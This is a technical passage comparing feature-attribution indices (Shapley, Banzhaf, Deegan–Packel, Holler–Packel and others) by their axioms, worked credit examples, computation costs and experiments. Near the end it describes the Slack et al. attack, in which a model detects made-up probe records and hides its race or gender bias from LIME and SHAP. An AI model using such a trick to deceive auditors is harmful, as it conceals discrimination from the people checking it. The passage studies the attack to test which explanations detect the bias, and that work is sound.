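| Tolerance, in thousands | Minimal sufficient sets | Job | Collateral | Guarantor |
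|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | job, collateral and guarantor | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 12 to just under 16 | job and collateral | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 16 to just under 20 | job | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 to just under 24 | job; collateral | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

At a tolerance of 12,000 the guarantor is irrelevant, although losing it would halve the limit. As the tolerance grows, collateral's score drops to zero and then becomes nonzero again. At tolerances below 12,000, the set of job and collateral, which leaves the limit 12,000 short, is worth as little as the empty set, which leaves it 24,000 short. The test also treats a limit that is too high the same as one that is too low by the same amount. The partial credit in Huang and colleagues' AxFi scores doesn't avoid the problem, because the adversarial examples those scores count are defined by the same tolerance.

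A threshold makes sense when the reader already has one in mind. For example, an applicant who needs 15,000 for a car cares whether the limit reaches that amount, and could reasonably ask which features guarantee that it does. Using a threshold also makes the game monotone for any model, which is useful.

### Adding up, or merging

The additivity axiom applies directly when a coalition's worth can be any number, whereas simple games needed the transfer axiom in its place. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both satisfy additivity, symmetry and the null player axiom, but differ in their fourth axiom.

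For Shapley it is efficiency. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out the proof, which works like the one for transfer. It breaks every game down into single-set games, in which a set is worth 1 if it contains all of some set $T$ and 0 otherwise, and each member of $T$ scores $1/|T|$. The credit limit is 8 times the game for the job, plus 4 times the game for collateral, plus 12 times the game for all three. The Shapley values are 8 + 12/3 = 12 for the job, 4 + 12/3 = 8 for collateral and 12/3 = 4 for the guarantor, which add up to 24.

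Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, used a condition on merging two players instead. If features $i$ and $j$ become one player, so that every set contains both or neither, the merged player must score what the two scored separately:

$$\beta_{ij}(\text{merged game}) = \beta_i(v) + \beta_j(v).$$

In the game for a set $T$ of $s$ features, merging two members leaves a set of $s-1$. Each member of the original set must therefore score half as much as each member of the merged set. When $T$ has only one feature, that feature scores 1, so each member of a set of $s$ features scores $1/2^{s-1}$, which is its Banzhaf value.

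| | Job | Collateral | Job and collateral, total | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, three players | 11 | 7 | 18 | 3 |
| Shapley, three players | 12 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Either value after merging job and collateral | | | 18 | 6 |

With two players, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are always equal. Merging the pair lowers its combined Shapley value by 2 points and leaves its combined Banzhaf value unchanged. But the guarantor's Banzhaf value doubles, because Lehrer's condition applies only to the pair.

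This matters when columns are duplicated. In the earlier example, storing salary in two columns lowered its total Shapley–Shubik score, but its raw Banzhaf total stays at 1/2. Adding a third column lowers the Banzhaf total to 3/8, because the condition covers only two players at a time.

### Semivalues

If we drop efficiency without replacing it, a family of scores remains. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) defines a *semivalue* as a score that is linear and symmetric, is never negative in a monotone game, and, if every feature adds a fixed amount to any set, gives each feature that amount.

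They prove that every such score comes from the polynomials used earlier for the loan rule. With numerical worths, $f_i(t)$ is the average amount that feature $i$ adds when each other feature is present with probability $t$:

$$f_i(t) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} t^{s}(1-t)^{n-s-1}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Every semivalue is the average of $f_i(t)$ when $t$ is drawn from some probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and each distribution gives a different one. The guarantor's polynomial is $12t^2$. The other two features have polynomials $12t^2 + 8$ and $12t^2 + 4$, where 8 and 4 are their fixed contributions.

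| Distribution of $t$ | Job | Collateral | Guarantor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (each feature alone) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Always 1/2 (Banzhaf) | 11 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Uniform (Shapley) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| Always 1 (remove one feature) | 20 | 16 | 12 | 48 |

Shapley is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency in every game. In the game for a set of $s$ features, each member's score is the average of $t^{s-1}$. Efficiency requires this average to be $1/s$, which holds for every $s$ only if $t$ is uniformly distributed.

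Dubey and colleagues give a reason to use the rest of the family. Efficiency is natural if the score describes a fair division, but a score can also describe the prospects of playing a given role in a game, which doesn't require dividing anything. The voting literature makes a similar distinction between a prize and influence.

### The best straight-line fit

We can also understand the two values without axioms or orders, by approximating the game with a formula that adds a fixed amount for each feature present. Hammer and Holzman, in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, show that if we choose the formula with the smallest total squared error over all sets, counting every set equally, the amounts are the Banzhaf values.

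This is because each feature appears in exactly half of the sets, independently of the others. The best amount is therefore the average worth of the sets with the feature, 13, minus the average worth of the sets without it, 2, which gives 11.

Hammer and Holzman quote a result of Charnes and others that the Shapley values also give a best fit. The formula must now be exact for the empty set and the full set, and the squared error for a set of $s$ features has weight $1/\binom{n-2}{s-1}$.

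| Features present | Credit limit | Banzhaf fit | Shapley fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Job | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Collateral | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Job and collateral | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Job and guarantor | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| Collateral and guarantor | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| All three | 24 | 18 | 24 |

For the full set, the Banzhaf formula gives −3 + 11 + 7 + 3 = 18, which is 6 below this applicant's actual limit. The Shapley formula matches that limit but is too high for every set between the empty set and the full set. Its total squared error is 240, compared with 72 for Banzhaf.

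With three features, the Shapley weights are all 1, so the Shapley values come from the equal-weight fit forced through the two end points. With four features, the two methods can give different results. If we add a loyalty card that the model ignores, the Banzhaf values are 11, 7, 3 and 0. Forcing the equal-weight fit to total 24 adds 0.75 to each, so the card gets credit for 750 euros. Hammer and Holzman consider giving credit to an ignored feature a serious drawback. The Shapley weights avoid it by counting sets of two half as much as sets of one or three. With ten features, a set of five counts 1/70 as much as a set of one, so the Shapley fit is mostly a fit to very small and very large sets.

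Solving either fit on a sample of sets is also a way to estimate the scores quickly.

### Should the scores add up to the output?

In finance there is a practical reason to want the parts to add up. US rules require lenders to notify applicants they turn down. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) points out that this means explaining which attributes contributed. The paper describes efficiency as the Shapley property "most appealing to the ML community". If the parts add up to the limit, a reader can see that nothing is missing, and each part is in euros.

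Il Idrissi and colleagues think the usual Shapley axioms do little to justify using Shapley values on models, and that efficiency is the one property an explanation must have, because it ties the scores to the quantity under study. They think SHAP appeals to people much more because it decomposes a prediction than because of how it averages over sets.

But this does not favor Shapley in particular. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families of efficient scores, one for every probability distribution over orders and one for every way of dividing up the extra worth that each set creates. If we always add the job first, collateral second and the guarantor last, they score 8, 4 and 12, which also adds up to 24. Ruling this out requires symmetry as well as the other axioms.

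Values that add up to the total can also mislead. The limit would fall to 12,000 if the guarantor withdrew, but an applicant who reads that the guarantor accounts for 4,000 of the 24,000 may expect it to fall only to 20,000.

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, argue against requiring efficiency. They note that multiplying every score by the same positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged, so a user who only wants a ranking doesn't need the scores to add up to the total. They also object that efficiency forces the Shapley value to give every set size the same total weight, even if a feature's contributions are more informative at some sizes than at others. Although rescaling finished scores doesn't change the ranking, requiring efficiency can, because it determines the weights.

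To show that Shapley rankings can be wrong, they use a model whose output is $1.5x_1 + x_2$. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and in one version their correlation is 0.6. They count a feature as more influential if the average output given that feature alone is closer to the actual output. In one case, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -2$, so the output is −0.5.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, given this feature | 2.1 | −3.8 |
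| Distance from the actual output | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Shapley value | 2.7 | −3.2 |
| Change from adding this feature last | 3.3 | −2.6 |

By their criterion $x_1$ is more influential, but $x_2$ has the larger Shapley value in absolute terms. This isn't very damaging to the Shapley value because, as the last row shows, the distance that remains when we know only $x_2$ is exactly the change from adding $x_1$ last. So with two features, their criterion always ranks them by how much each changes the output when added last, and the example shows only that the Shapley value is a different measure. It is reasonable to ask whether a good explanation should recover the output from as few features as possible, but that is the point in dispute.

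Kwon and Zou address this by learning the weights for the set sizes from data. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) cites their work as part of the evidence that other semivalues often do better than the Shapley value in practical tasks.

The case for making the scores add up seems stronger for a price or a credit limit, provided nobody takes a feature's share to be the effect of removing it. The case is weak for a ranking, and whoever computes the scores should choose the weights for some other reason. Normalising Banzhaf scores is a risky compromise because they can be negative when the model outputs a number, unlike in a simple game. For example, two features can score 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so no rescaling can give them a non-zero total.

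### The case for Banzhaf in machine learning

Part of this case comes from a paper by Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) that favoured Shapley. Their *quantitative input influence* measures how much a model's output changes when some of its inputs change at random. According to Patel and colleagues, Datta, Sen and Zick argued that monotonicity suits explanations better than linearity. Monotonicity means that if a feature adds at least as much to every set in one model as in another, it should score at least as high in the first model. This is easier to defend than linearity, which is a rule about adding two models together. But monotonicity doesn't decide between Shapley and Banzhaf. Young showed that combining it with symmetry and efficiency gives Shapley. Patel and colleagues replace efficiency with Lehrer's merging condition, extended to sets of features, and get Banzhaf.

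They needed the extension because single scores hide how features work together. In a film review containing the phrase "not a bad movie", the scoring tool LIME gives strong negative scores to both "not" and "bad", although the review is positive and would become negative without either word. Patel and colleagues score pairs with the *Banzhaf interaction index*, the average over all sets $S$ of the other features of

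$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

This is what two features add jointly beyond what they add separately, and a similar formula covers larger sets. In the credit example, every pair scores 6 and the three features together score 12. Patel and colleagues prove that the index is the only one that satisfies monotonicity, symmetry, the merging condition and a requirement that fixes the score of the full set. The index also extends the straight-line fit. If the fitted formula also includes an amount for each pair, the best amounts for the pairs are these scores.

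*Data Banzhaf* (2023), by Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia, makes a different argument. It scores training examples rather than features. The worth of a set of examples is the performance of a model trained on it, and because training is partly random, that worth can vary between runs. Wang and Jia prove that among all semivalues, Banzhaf withstands the most noise before the ranking of two players changes.

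Banzhaf's advantage comes from its equal weights. The gap between the scores of players $i$ and $j$ is a weighted average of $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})$ over the sets $S$ that contain neither, and the weights sum to 1 for every semivalue. If each worth has an independent error of the same typical size, the error in this average is smallest when all the weights are equal. With ten players, the standard deviation of the error in the gap is 0.09 times that of a single worth's error for Banzhaf and 0.24 times for Shapley.

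This matters less for features. The model is already trained, so in the feature effect game each worth is an exact output. Errors arise when we estimate an average output from a sample, and a larger sample reduces them. Equal weights also help only if the players' contributions differ in middle-sized sets, since these sets make up most of the Banzhaf average.

### When every feature scores zero

A feature's effects can cancel, as they did in some of the SHAP examples, and Naudot and colleagues show that this can happen to all the features at once. In their example with three features, the sets $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ are worth 1 and every other set is worth 0. Feature $x_1$ adds 1 to the empty set and takes 1 away from $\{x_2, x_3\}$. Both steps have weight 1/3 in its Shapley value, so it scores zero. Feature $x_2$ adds 1 to $\{x_3\}$ and takes 1 away from $\{x_1\}$, and $x_3$ does the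 same with the roles swapped, so they also score zero.

The Banzhaf values are also zero, so the best linear fit to this game is a constant. The polynomial for $x_1$ is $(1-t)^2 - t^2 = 1 - 2t$, so any semivalue for which $t$ averages 1/2 gives $x_1$ a score of zero. The polynomials for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are zero for every $t$, so no semivalue gives either of them any credit.

Because of efficiency, the Shapley values can all be zero only if the full set is worth the same as the empty one, meaning that the case has the same output as the reference. The Banzhaf values can all be zero even when the outputs differ. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of three switches are on and 0 otherwise, and that all three are on in the case and off in the reference. Flipping any switch always changes the output, yet each switch has a Banzhaf value of (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0, while its Shapley value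 is 1/3.

Naudot and colleagues prove that neither value can be zero for every feature in a monotone game, unless every set is worth zero. Adding a feature to a set never lowers its worth in such a game, so contributions can't cancel, and at least one feature must raise the worth between the empty set and the full one. The sufficiency game is monotone, so its explanation of an output can't be zero for every feature if the output can vary by more than the tolerance.

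Anyone who wants to keep the numbers can use interaction scores instead. In Naudot and colleagues' example, the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$ has a Banzhaf interaction score of 1, and each of them paired with $x_1$ scores −1. These scores describe the game much better than three individual values of zero. For the three switches, even the pairs score zero, and only the score of 4 for all three together shows that the model uses them.

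## The cost of computing each index

A model with 30 features has more than a billion sets of features, and all four indices sum over those sets or over the minimal sufficient ones among them. Computing an index therefore requires finding the worth of single sets and combining the worths of a very large number of them. The amount of computation needed to find a set's worth depends on the game and the model, while the amount needed to combine the worths also depends on the index.

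### The worth of a single set

In the sufficiency game, we have to check whether any input that shares the fixed values gets a different decision. Some models have a shortcut. For a points rule, we give every other feature its worst value and check the total. For a decision tree, we check that every path ending in a different decision conflicts with at least one fixed value. Biradar and colleagues also mention fast algorithms for monotone models and naive Bayes classifiers. Neural networks and tree ensembles generally have no shortcut, so researchers write the model and the question as constraints for a general-purpose solver. The solver either finds an input with a different decision or proves that none exists. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the model.

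In the expected-value game, we need the average output over those inputs instead. Computing it exactly is a counting problem, which is harder in theory than searching for one exception, but in practice a sample is often enough. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) filled in a neural network's missing features from 50 other cases and averaged the outputs. With a yes-or-no model, an approval rate estimated from 50 draws would usually be within about 0.14 of the true rate.

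A sample can't establish a guarantee in the same way. If one input in a million is an exception, 50,000 draws will probably miss it, and the set will wrongly count as sufficient.

### Points rules with small whole numbers

For a linear model with a cutoff, the sufficiency game is a weighted voting game, and checking one set takes only a few additions. Computing an index from all the sets is still hard. A feature worth one point is critical exactly when the other features in the set total one point less than the quota, so computing its Banzhaf index amounts to counting the sets with that total. This counting problem is *#P-complete*. A fast method for it would also count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and hardly anyone expects such a method to exist. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that the Shapley–Shubik index of a weighted voting game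 is equally hard to compute.

The difficulty goes away when the points are small whole numbers, because many sets then have the same total and we can count them together. For B in the loan rule, we start with a tally that contains only the empty set, at 0 points, and add the other four conditions one at a time. For each condition, we add to the tally a copy of itself, shifted up by that condition's points. The final tally covers all 16 sets without B.

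| Total points | 0 | 15 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sets without B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

B is critical when the others total between 31 and 50 points, which happens in 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 sets. Shapley–Shubik needs a separate tally for each set size. With 100 features and a quota of 1,000, a single tally takes about 100,000 additions per feature, whereas checking the sets one by one means going through 2<sup>99</sup> of them.

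The same method works for Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel. If the conditions are ordered from most points to fewest, a sufficient set is minimal if it fails without its last member, since dropping any other member loses at least as many points. E completes a minimal set when the earlier conditions total between 36 and 50, which happens for AC, AD and BCD. D completes one with AC, B completes one with A, and C completes none, so there are five minimal sets. With a larger rule, a tally would count them without listing them.

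Each extra digit in the points makes the tally ten times as long. The coefficients of a trained logistic regression have many digits. Rounding them shortens the tally, but the resulting scores are exact only for a slightly different model.

### When averages are enough

In the expected-value game, a shortcut gives the Banzhaf value without going through the sets. Suppose again that half of all applicants meet each loan condition, independently. The Banzhaf value gives each condition other than B an even chance of being in the set. Applicants certainly meet a condition in the set and meet one outside it half the time, so they meet each of these conditions with probability 3/4. B's Banzhaf value is then the chance of approval when B is certainly met (0.855) minus the chance when B is met half the time (0.744). This gives 0.111, close to B's SHAP score of 0.100.

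In *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025) prove that two averages are enough whenever independent coin tosses, fair or not, decide which features are in the set. The Shapley value isn't of this kind and needs more averages. If each feature is included with the same probability $t$ instead of an even chance, the difference between the two averages is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n-1$, so its values at $n$ points determine it. Averaging this polynomial over $t$, as before, gives the Shapley value, which therefore takes $2n$ averages, or ten for the loan rule. The same polynomial gives every index whose weights depend only on the size of the set.

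The reverse is also true if an index gives some weight to adding a feature to the empty set. Anyone who can compute such an index quickly can also compute the model's average output quickly. This is easy to see for the Shapley value, because the scores sum to the output for this case minus the average output. For Banzhaf, the proof needs polynomials again. The condition matters because an index that only considers removing one feature from the full set can be easy to compute even when the model's average output is hard to compute.

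The tractable models for Shapley and Banzhaf are therefore those whose average output is easy to compute. Barceló and colleagues list linear regression, decision trees and certain logical circuits and formulas. The average for a tree is the output at each leaf times the chance of reaching it, summed over the leaves. Logistic regression is hard if the output is a probability, but easy if the output is the weighted sum inside it, which is linear. Models that approve anyone who meets all the conditions on at least one of several lists are also hard, even if the lists are easy to read. All of these results assume independent features.

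None of this carries over to the sufficiency game, because the average chance of agreement over many sets doesn't determine for how many of them the chance is exactly 1.

### Decision trees and ensembles

Decision trees reduce the computation further, especially for the Banzhaf value. Suppose a leaf requires passing three tests on different features, half of all cases pass each test, and an applicant passes all three. If a feature is fixed at the applicant's value, the chance of passing its test is 1; otherwise it is 1/2. The average over random sets of fixed features is 3/4. The leaf's output therefore enters each feature's Banzhaf value with weight 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/32, where 1/2 is the increase from fixing that feature. A program can keep a single running product as it moves down the tree. For the Shapley value, each 3/4 becomes an expression in $t$, the probability that a feature is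 fixed, so the product is a polynomial that gets longer as the tree gets deeper.

In 2022, Adam Karczmarz and colleagues published an exact algorithm for computing Banzhaf values on tree ensembles. Its running time is proportional to the total number of leaves. Tree SHAP, the standard method for Shapley values on trees, takes longer by a factor of the tree depth squared.

Filom's *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* computes the scores in advance and stores them in look-up tables. The method suits CatBoost, which builds symmetric trees, where all branches at the same level apply the same test. Such a tree can't use more features than it has levels, so each tree is a small game, and additivity lets us sum the scores over the trees. In an ensemble of 1,000 trees trained on a physics dataset with 28 features, each tree used about seven features. Building the tables took 51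 seconds, or 19 with several processor threads, and they filled 32 megabytes. Explaining 100 cases then took 0.07 seconds. The method also works for Banzhaf values.

A faster method can change the game whose index is computed. The common version of Tree SHAP handles a missing feature by following both branches and weighting them by how many training cases went each way. Filom gives two trees that compute the same function, yet this method ranks their features differently. The example has two features, and with two players the Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal, so Banzhaf values computed by branch weighting have the same problem. Liu and colleagues used Banzhaf values computed this way as the correct answers in their main tests.

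### Estimating scores from a sample of sets

For models with no shortcut, we can estimate the Banzhaf index by checking a random sample of sets. In the sufficiency game, this index is the chance that a feature is critical in a random set. By a standard bound, 738 sets are enough to put the estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence, however many features there are. Shapley–Shubik allows an even better method because each random order has one pivotal feature and the game is monotone, so we can find that feature by repeatedly halving the part of the order that must contain it. This takes seven solver queries for 100 features, and each order contributes to the estimates for all of them.

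But an error of 0.05 is too large when 100 features share a total of 1. Reducing it to 0.005 takes about 73,800 orders, which require more than half a million queries. At one second per query, this would take six days.

When the model outputs a number, the plain Monte Carlo method estimates the index for one feature at a time, by averaging how much that feature adds to the worth of random sets. Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia's method uses every sampled set for every feature. It subtracts the average worth of the sets without a feature from the average worth of the sets with it. These estimates are noisy because the worths are often much larger than the differences between them. Liu and colleagues found this method less accurate than plain Monte Carlo on datasets with many features.

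Kernel Banzhaf relies on the fact that the Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear fit to the game. It draws random sets of features, adds the complement of each to the sample, computes the worth of every set and estimates the coefficients by least squares. The complements help because they reverse every feature's status, so any part of the worth that is the same for a set and its complement cancels out. Apart from computing the worths, the running time is proportional to $mn^2$ for $m$ sets and $n$ features.

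The method has an error guarantee. With on the order of $n\log(n/\delta) + n/(\delta\epsilon)$ sets, the estimates $\hat\beta$ satisfy

$$\|\hat\beta - \beta\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\beta\|^2$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\gamma$ is the squared error of the best line divided by the squared size of its fitted values. The guarantee is therefore weak for a game that no straight line fits well, and nobody knows $\gamma$ in advance.

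Liu and colleagues compared Kernel Banzhaf with two improved versions of Kernel SHAP, which fits Shapley values in a similar way. They used ensembles of 100 trees on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features, and measured each method's error relative to the size of the exact values it was estimating. Kernel Banzhaf was more accurate on the larger datasets, and its advantage grew with the number of features. On the smallest dataset, with 8 features and only 256 possible feature sets, the Shapley methods did better because they never draw the same set twice. Banzhaf values therefore take less computation to estimate for large models, but this is a reason to prefer them only if either value would answer the question.

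One drawback of regression for explanations is that it usually gives a small nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. Plain Monte Carlo gives such a feature exactly zero, because it adds nothing to any set. In a later version of the paper, Kernel Banzhaf was best at recovering the order of the top features, but Monte Carlo was best at ordering all the features, because many had scores close to zero.

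### Listing the minimal sufficient sets

Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel are usually computed from the full list of minimal sufficient sets. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), the usual way to produce the list is to adapt MARCO, an algorithm for finding minimal sets of contradictory constraints. The adaptation uses the fact that minimal changing sets are the minimal hitting sets of minimal sufficient sets. Yu and colleagues' version works as follows.

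1. Find a minimal set of features that shares a feature with every minimal sufficient set found so far and isn't already on the list of changing sets. If there is none, stop.
2. Ask the solver whether changing these features can alter the decision. If so, add them to the list of minimal changing sets.
3. If not, the remaining features are sufficient. Try dropping them one at a time, keeping each one whose removal breaks the guarantee, and add the result to the list of minimal sufficient sets.
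4. Go back to step 1.

Here is one possible run for the applicant who meets all five loan conditions.

| Round | Features to change | Features held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | ABCDE | sufficient, shrinks to AB |
| 2 | A | BCDE | sufficient and already minimal |
| 3 | B | ACDE | sufficient, shrinks to ACD |
| 4 | B and C | ADE | sufficient and already minimal |
| 5 | B and D | ACE | sufficient and already minimal |
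| 6 to 12 | AB, AC, AD, AE, BCD, BCE, BDE | the rest, 45 or 50 points | minimal changing sets |

After round 12 no candidates remain, so both lists are complete. Each round adds one set to one of the lists, and the run continues until both are complete, so it takes a very long time if either list is long.

A decision tree from Huang and colleagues shows how long the list of minimal sufficient sets can get. Its features come in blocks of three, and each block has two minimal changing sets, {1,2} and {2,3}. To guarantee the decision, we must fix either feature 2 or both 1 and 3 in every block. With 20 blocks, the tree has 60 features and only 40 minimal changing sets, but 2<sup>20</sup> minimal sufficient sets, just over a million.

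This example proves only that listing the minimal sufficient sets is slow. The choices in different blocks are independent, so we can tell without listing the sets that every feature belongs to exactly half of them and has a formal feature attribution of 1/2. The example therefore doesn't prove Huang and colleagues' claim that their AxFi scores, which need only the minimal changing sets, can take less computation than formal feature attribution. Their argument about the responsibility index is stronger, because finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

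A general proof of hardness comes from Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*. They show that computing the attribution is #P-hard even for someone who already has all the minimal changing sets, and even if each of these is a pair. A simple argument is to draw the features as points and the pairs as lines, so that a sufficient set must contain at least one end of every line. Let $N$ be the number of minimal sufficient sets, and add a new feature with a line to each of the others. Every old minimal set is still minimal once we add the new feature to it, and the only minimal set without the new feature consists of all the old ones. The new feature's attribution is therefore $N/(N+1)$, which reveals $N$, and counting such sets is #P-complete. (The proof printed in the 2023 version uses a different construction that miscounts for some drawings, such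 as three points in a row, but the theorem is correct.)

The Banzhaf index is no easier to compute from the same starting point. If we add two new features joined by a line only to each other, the first is critical in exactly those sufficient sets that lack the second. Its Banzhaf index therefore determines the number of sufficient sets for the original features, and counting those sets is also #P-complete.

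### Stopping early

We can also stop MARCO at any time and compute the scores from the sets found so far. In the run above, the attributions change as follows.

| After round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 (exact) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

B falls from first place to last. With thousands of sets the scores settle more smoothly, and Yu and colleagues found that the estimates steadily approached the exact values as they allowed more time. The variety of the early sets helps. Each candidate for change shares a feature with every minimal sufficient set already listed. A new sufficient set contains none of the candidate's features, so it differs from all the earlier ones.

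Later in a run, most rounds produce only changing sets, as rounds 6 to 12 do here, and the scores stop improving. The program in Yu and colleagues' second paper therefore starts this way and switches to searching directly for minimal sufficient sets when new ones become rare.

If we stop either version early, we have no bound on the error, because the sets found so far aren't a random sample of the whole list. Drawing a uniform random sample is harder than it looks. If we start from ABCDE many times and try dropping the conditions in a random order, we get AB with probability 2/5, BCDE with probability 1/5 and each of the other three sets with probability 2/15. B's estimated attribution would then converge to 0.60 and C's to 0.47, which reverses their true order. This is a practical reason to use Shapley–Shubik or Banzhaf when explaining a large model requires a known margin of error.

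### Measured running times

Huang and colleagues used a laptop to time AxFi, SHAP and weighted formal feature attribution (the Deegan–Packel index) on 50 test cases per dataset. These are some of the average times.

| Model | Dataset | Deegan–Packel | AxFi | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Adult | 0.020 | 0.006 | 26.251 |
| Single tree | Recidivism | 0.039 | 0.009 | 25.979 |
| Boosted trees | Diabetes | 0.846 | 0.969 | 0.001 |
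| Boosted trees | Vehicle | 432.669 | 492.592 | 0.001 |
| Logistic regression | Openstack | 0.049 | 0.262 | 0.017 |

The paper doesn't state the unit for its running times. Seconds seem likely, but only the ratios between times can be used, and some of those are misleading. SHAP looks thousands of times slower than AxFi on single trees only because Huang and colleagues had to use the general-purpose Kernel SHAP, since Tree SHAP didn't support the software that had produced the trees.

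AxFi is about three times as fast as Deegan–Packel on the Adult tree, where minimal changing sets are easy to find and weigh. It is slower on the other two kinds of model because it also has to estimate a weight for each minimal changing set. Huang and colleagues used 5,000 samples per set for this estimate.

The Vehicle result is the most relevant to using the sufficiency game on realistic models. The ensemble had only 20 trees of depth 3 per class, which is small by current standards, yet both logic-based scores took over 400,000 times as long to compute as SHAP. SHAP can process each tree separately and add up the results. Whether a set of features guarantees the prediction depends on the total over all the trees, so the solver has to consider the trees together for every set on a long list.

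For long lists, Huang and colleagues suggest checking the guarantee only over a sample of inputs, as nuSHAP does. This requires no solver. Each sampled input with a different decision gives a set of features on which it differs from the case. The sets that contain no smaller set are the minimal changing sets, so a sample of 1,000 inputs produces at most 1,000 of them. AxFi scores can be computed directly from these sets, but there can still be too many minimal sufficient sets to list.

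## What experiments comparing the indices have found

Most published experiments compare scores based on minimal sufficient sets with SHAP and LIME, and give much less information about how the indices differ from one another. In one experiment, researchers hid a bias in a model and checked which scores revealed it.

### A model built to hide its bias

Biradar and colleagues borrowed an attack that Slack and four co-authors published in 2020. The attack uses a model with a detector that predicts whether a record is realistic. If so, the model bases its decision on race or gender alone. Otherwise, it uses harmless features uncorrelated with race or gender. The model applies the biased rule to most real people, so a good explanation should usually rank race or gender first.

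LIME and SHAP are easy to fool in this way because they query the model on made-up records. LIME varies the case at random and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, while the SHAP tool mixes the case's values with values from other records. The made-up records are often implausible, such as a 20-year-old with thirty earlier convictions, and the model applies the harmless rule to them, so most of the outputs the two tools collect come from that rule.

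The experiment used two datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, whom a commercial tool had labelled as high or low risk. The biased rule used race, and the harmless rule checked whether two invented yes-or-no features differed. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. Here the biased rule used gender, and the harmless rule used loan payments as a share of income. Biradar and colleagues listed all the minimal sufficient sets for each test case and ranked the features by each score. Features with equal scores share a rank, so two can come first in the same case.

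| Share of cases in which the feature comes first | Attacked tool | Responsibility | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS, attack on LIME** | | | | |
| Race | 0% | 92.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| First invented feature | 49.2% | 60.1% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| **COMPAS, attack on SHAP** | | | | |
| Race | 41.6% | 94.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| First invented feature | 25.2% | 60.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
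| **German Credit, attack on LIME** | | | | |
| Gender | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Loan payments | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| **German Credit, attack on SHAP** | | | | |
| Gender | 0% | 93% | 87% | 87% |
| Loan payments | 96% | 55% | 17% | 17% |

The responsibility index's apparent lead is largely due to ties. Under the attack on LIME, it ranked race first in 92.1% of COMPAS cases and the first invented feature first in 60.1%, so the two must have tied for first in at least 52.2%. Race therefore ranked first without that feature in at most 39.9% of cases, compared with at least 68.8% for Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel.

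A higher percentage for race isn't always better, either. Biradar and colleagues report that when their scores didn't put race first, the detector had mistaken a real defendant's record for an unrealistic one. In those cases the model used the invented features, so the scores were right not to put race first.

### Why the test can't separate the indices

If changing race alone leaves a realistic record looking realistic, the change flips the decision. Every sufficient set must then include race, which makes race critical in all of them, so no feature can score higher on Shapley–Shubik, Banzhaf, Deegan–Packel, Holler–Packel or responsibility. Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf weren't in the experiment, but they would also have put race first in these cases. The simple test of changing one feature at a time would have done the same.

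The indices can still differ in how far they put race ahead of other features. Suppose a record has ten yes-or-no fields and looks realistic only if all ten are "yes". The model follows a sensitive feature if the record looks realistic and a harmless one if it doesn't. For a realistic record where following either feature gives a "yes", the minimal sufficient sets are the sensitive feature with the harmless one, and the sensitive feature with all ten fields. The SHAP scores below are calculated with all inputs equally likely.

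| | Sensitive feature | Harmless feature | Each of the ten fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.091 | 0.409 | 0 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.508 | 0.417 | 0.008 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 0.0005 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.295 | 0.250 | 0.045 |
| Holler–Packel, share of sets | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.091 |

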